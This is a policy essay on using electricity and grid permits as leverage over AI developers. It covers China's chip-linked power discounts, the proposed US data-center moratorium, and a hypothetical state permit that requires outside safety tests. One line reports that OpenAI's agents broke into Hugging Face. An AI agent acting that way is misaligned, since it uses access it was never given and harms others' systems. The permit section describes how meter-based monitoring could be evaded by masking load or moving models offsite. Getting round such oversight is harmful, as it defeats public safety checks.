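China has gone further in using electricity to influence which AI chips companies use. Large projects there need an energy review before construction, and the national planning agency sets efficiency targets for data centers. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that the agency had advised companies to use chips that met strict efficiency rules, and that the H20, which NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market, did not meet them. In November the newspaper reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese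 chips, and that sites with foreign chips did not qualify.

The discounts responded to complaints from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba that Chinese chips cost more to run. The chips reportedly needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than the H20 for the same work. If a data center's bill with H20s was 100, then at half price the bill with Chinese chips would be:

100 × 1.3 × 0.5 = 65

100 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 75

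So the full discount would more than cover the cost of the extra electricity. It probably did not determine which chips companies bought, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, and the US government was restricting the supply of NVIDIA's best chips while the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the weaker ones. The discount lowered the cost of a choice that both governments were already forcing on the companies.

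Of the three countries, only China has used electricity to affect how companies develop AI, because a developer that changes chips has to rewrite software and may train more slowly. Even so, the reported condition is about whose chips a data center contains. Beijing has separate rules for what models may say to the public, and it enforces them through registration and security reviews rather than the grid. (The UAE did make promises about AI, but to get chips from the United States, and it was the one supplying the power.)

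### A halt until Congress regulates AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a much bigger exchange on 25 March 2026, in which developers could not build more AI data centers until Congress regulated AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) calls this a reasonable pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity." Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

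The bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, which it defines partly by a load above 20 MW. WIRED's *Bernie Sanders and AOC are pushing a moratorium on data center construction* (2026) reports that the halt would end only after Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects. Some are local, such as electricity bills and the environment. Others concern AI products, which must not harm workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity." Sanders said that by safeguards he meant that "the government reviews and approves AI products before they are released," according to PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*.

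The best argument for the bill is that a deadlock in Congress would stop construction instead of allowing it. At present, a company that dislikes regulation only has to prevent a vote, but under the moratorium it would have a strong reason to help write an AI law that could pass. The halt would also be easier to enforce than a ban on certain models, because officials can find a construction site. The 20 MW threshold is low enough to cover a building with about 7,000 Blackwell chips.

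American developers could not easily avoid the bill's requirements by moving abroad. The bill would ban exports of computing hardware to any country without similar laws, so they could not send their chips to Abu Dhabi, for example.

The case against it starts with the data centers that already exist, which could keep training models. Suppose the halt lasted two years and developers replaced their old chips with ones that do 33 to 52 percent more computing per watt each year, the range EPRI assumed. The computing they could get from the same power would grow by:

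1.33² ≈ 1.8 times

1.52² ≈ 2.3 times

The computing used in the largest training runs has grown by about 4.2 times a year, or almost 18 times in two years. The halt would therefore slow growth considerably, but developers could shift capacity from their users to training. The bill would restrain developers more if replacing chips counted as "upgrading" a data center, because the efficiency gains would then stop too.

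The bill would also affect many companies that train nothing dangerous. A data center that only runs finished models for hospitals or banks could easily use more than 20 MW. Chinese developers could continue, though with fewer American chips. The condition for ending the halt is vague. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* quotes language requiring a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people." Congress could declare a weak law sufficient, or leave the halt in place for years because it could not agree on a strong one.

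Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the moratorium bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed in September with a more direct bill, which would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that this bill includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison and is also unlikely to pass.

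The September bill regulates the models without using data centers as leverage. It would apply to a developer that already had all the electricity it needed, but not to a data center that only stored photographs. It therefore fits Sanders's concern about human survival better than the moratorium does, although the moratorium may have more popular support. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that voters helped pass 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers in the midterm elections. Sanders called this "an unmistakable message" to Congress. Voters may have been concerned about electricity bills, but a politician who wants to slow AI could still use the result.

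### What has constrained developers in 2026

None of the main constraints on how developers train, test or release models in 2026 came from a decision about electricity. State legislatures and the European Union passed AI laws, the Pentagon used its purchasing power, and the White House asked for a voluntary agreement. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also paused some of its own training for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

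| Constraint | What it covers | How it arose | Role of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, reports on new models and incidents | State law | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Transparency and safety incidents | State law | None, though the governor announced its new office and the data center moratorium together |
| EU AI Act | Testing, security and incident reports for the most capable models | European law | None |
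| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Contractors' use of Claude in defense work | Procurement law | None |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Voluntary agreement with the president | None reported |
| OpenAI's pause in August 2026 | Some training of its latest models | Company decision after a security incident | None |

The European law shows that a government can threaten a developer with a large loss without supplying its electricity. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year could owe up to $600 million, close to what an idle one-gigawatt site loses in a month. The law applies to models on the European market wherever their makers trained them, so a developer can't avoid it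 by building in Ohio. It could leave the European market, but it would lose its customers there.

The table may understate what governments could get in return for electricity. Governments have only recently begun to refuse large data centers, and most could use AI laws or purchasing rules before they had a gigawatt site to bargain over. But New York had both an AI law and a data center moratorium in July and did not link them.

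### A permit that requires a safety test

Suppose a state decides to allow electricity for a new one-gigawatt campus only if the developer agrees to have outside experts test any frontier model trained there before releasing it.

Neither the state's utility commission nor FERC has the authority to make model testing a condition of a grid connection, so the legislature would need to pass a law. The law might bar any data center above 100 MW from opening unless its owner agrees to the testing of every model trained there with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

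The developer could challenge the law by arguing that the state was regulating business nationwide, since a model released in one state is usually available in all of them. It might also cite *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that if a building permit requires an owner to give up property, the requirement must be connected to the harm the building would cause. Testing a model has little to do with a building's traffic or noise. The state would reply that a test takes nobody's property. The developer would answer that its model is a trade secret, which the law treats as a kind of property. The state would have a reasonable case, but a court could suspend the condition while it decided.

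The federal government might sue as well. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. The order exempted state rules on data center infrastructure from the national law he wanted Congress to pass, so the two sides would probably argue over whether the condition was an AI law or an infrastructure rule. The Energy Department could more easily put the same condition in a lease at a site like Portsmouth, because a company that disliked the terms could decline to rent the land.

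The law would also have to cover a developer that rents its campus, as OpenAI will at Portsmouth. The state could require the owner to include the testing condition in the tenant's lease and to let the state enforce it.

Inspection is harder. Using Epoch AI's figure of about 2,930 watts per Blackwell chip, including cooling and other overhead, one gigawatt runs roughly 340,000 chips. If each does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the campus would reach the law's threshold in:

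10²⁶ ÷ (340,000 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 294,000 seconds, or 3.4 days

If a power meter showed full load for a week, an inspector would therefore know that the developer could have trained a covered model twice. But serving millions of users might produce the same reading. The pattern of power use could help distinguish the two, because the chips in a training run tend to speed up and slow down together, while users' requests rise and fall with the time of day. However, the batteries that protect the grid from the swings caused by training would also hide them from a meter on the grid side.

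A government can't tell from a developer's electricity use what a model is learning. Teaching a model chemistry takes about as much power as teaching it French. A developer can also add a dangerous skill to a finished model with a little extra training, which would barely increase its electricity use.

Low readings are more informative. A site that drew only 10 MW for three months could have done about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations with the same chips, roughly a quarter of the threshold. An inspector could conclude that the site had not trained a covered model by itself, though it might have done part of a run split among several sites.

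To find out which models need testing, the state would have to see the developer's records of what each group of chips was doing. An inspector could check these records against the electricity meter. If the records account for 400 MW and the site drew 900 MW, the inspector should ask about the rest. The outside experts would then need access to the model itself, and a digital fingerprint of its file to confirm later that the developer had released the version they tested. However, the developer could copy the model from the campus to another site and have it tested there, or release it from there without a test.

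If the state shut down the campus after an untested release, the owner would lose more than $21 million a day, but the model would keep running elsewhere. The shutdown would also punish every other user of the site. Refusing power for the next group of buildings would be a better penalty, and it could cost far more than a fine under SB 53.

Even then, the loss might fall on the wrong company. At Portsmouth, OpenAI will begin paying only as completed capacity becomes available. If a regulator held up a finished building there because OpenAI had released an untested model, OpenAI would get its new computing power late, but SB Energy would lose the rent.
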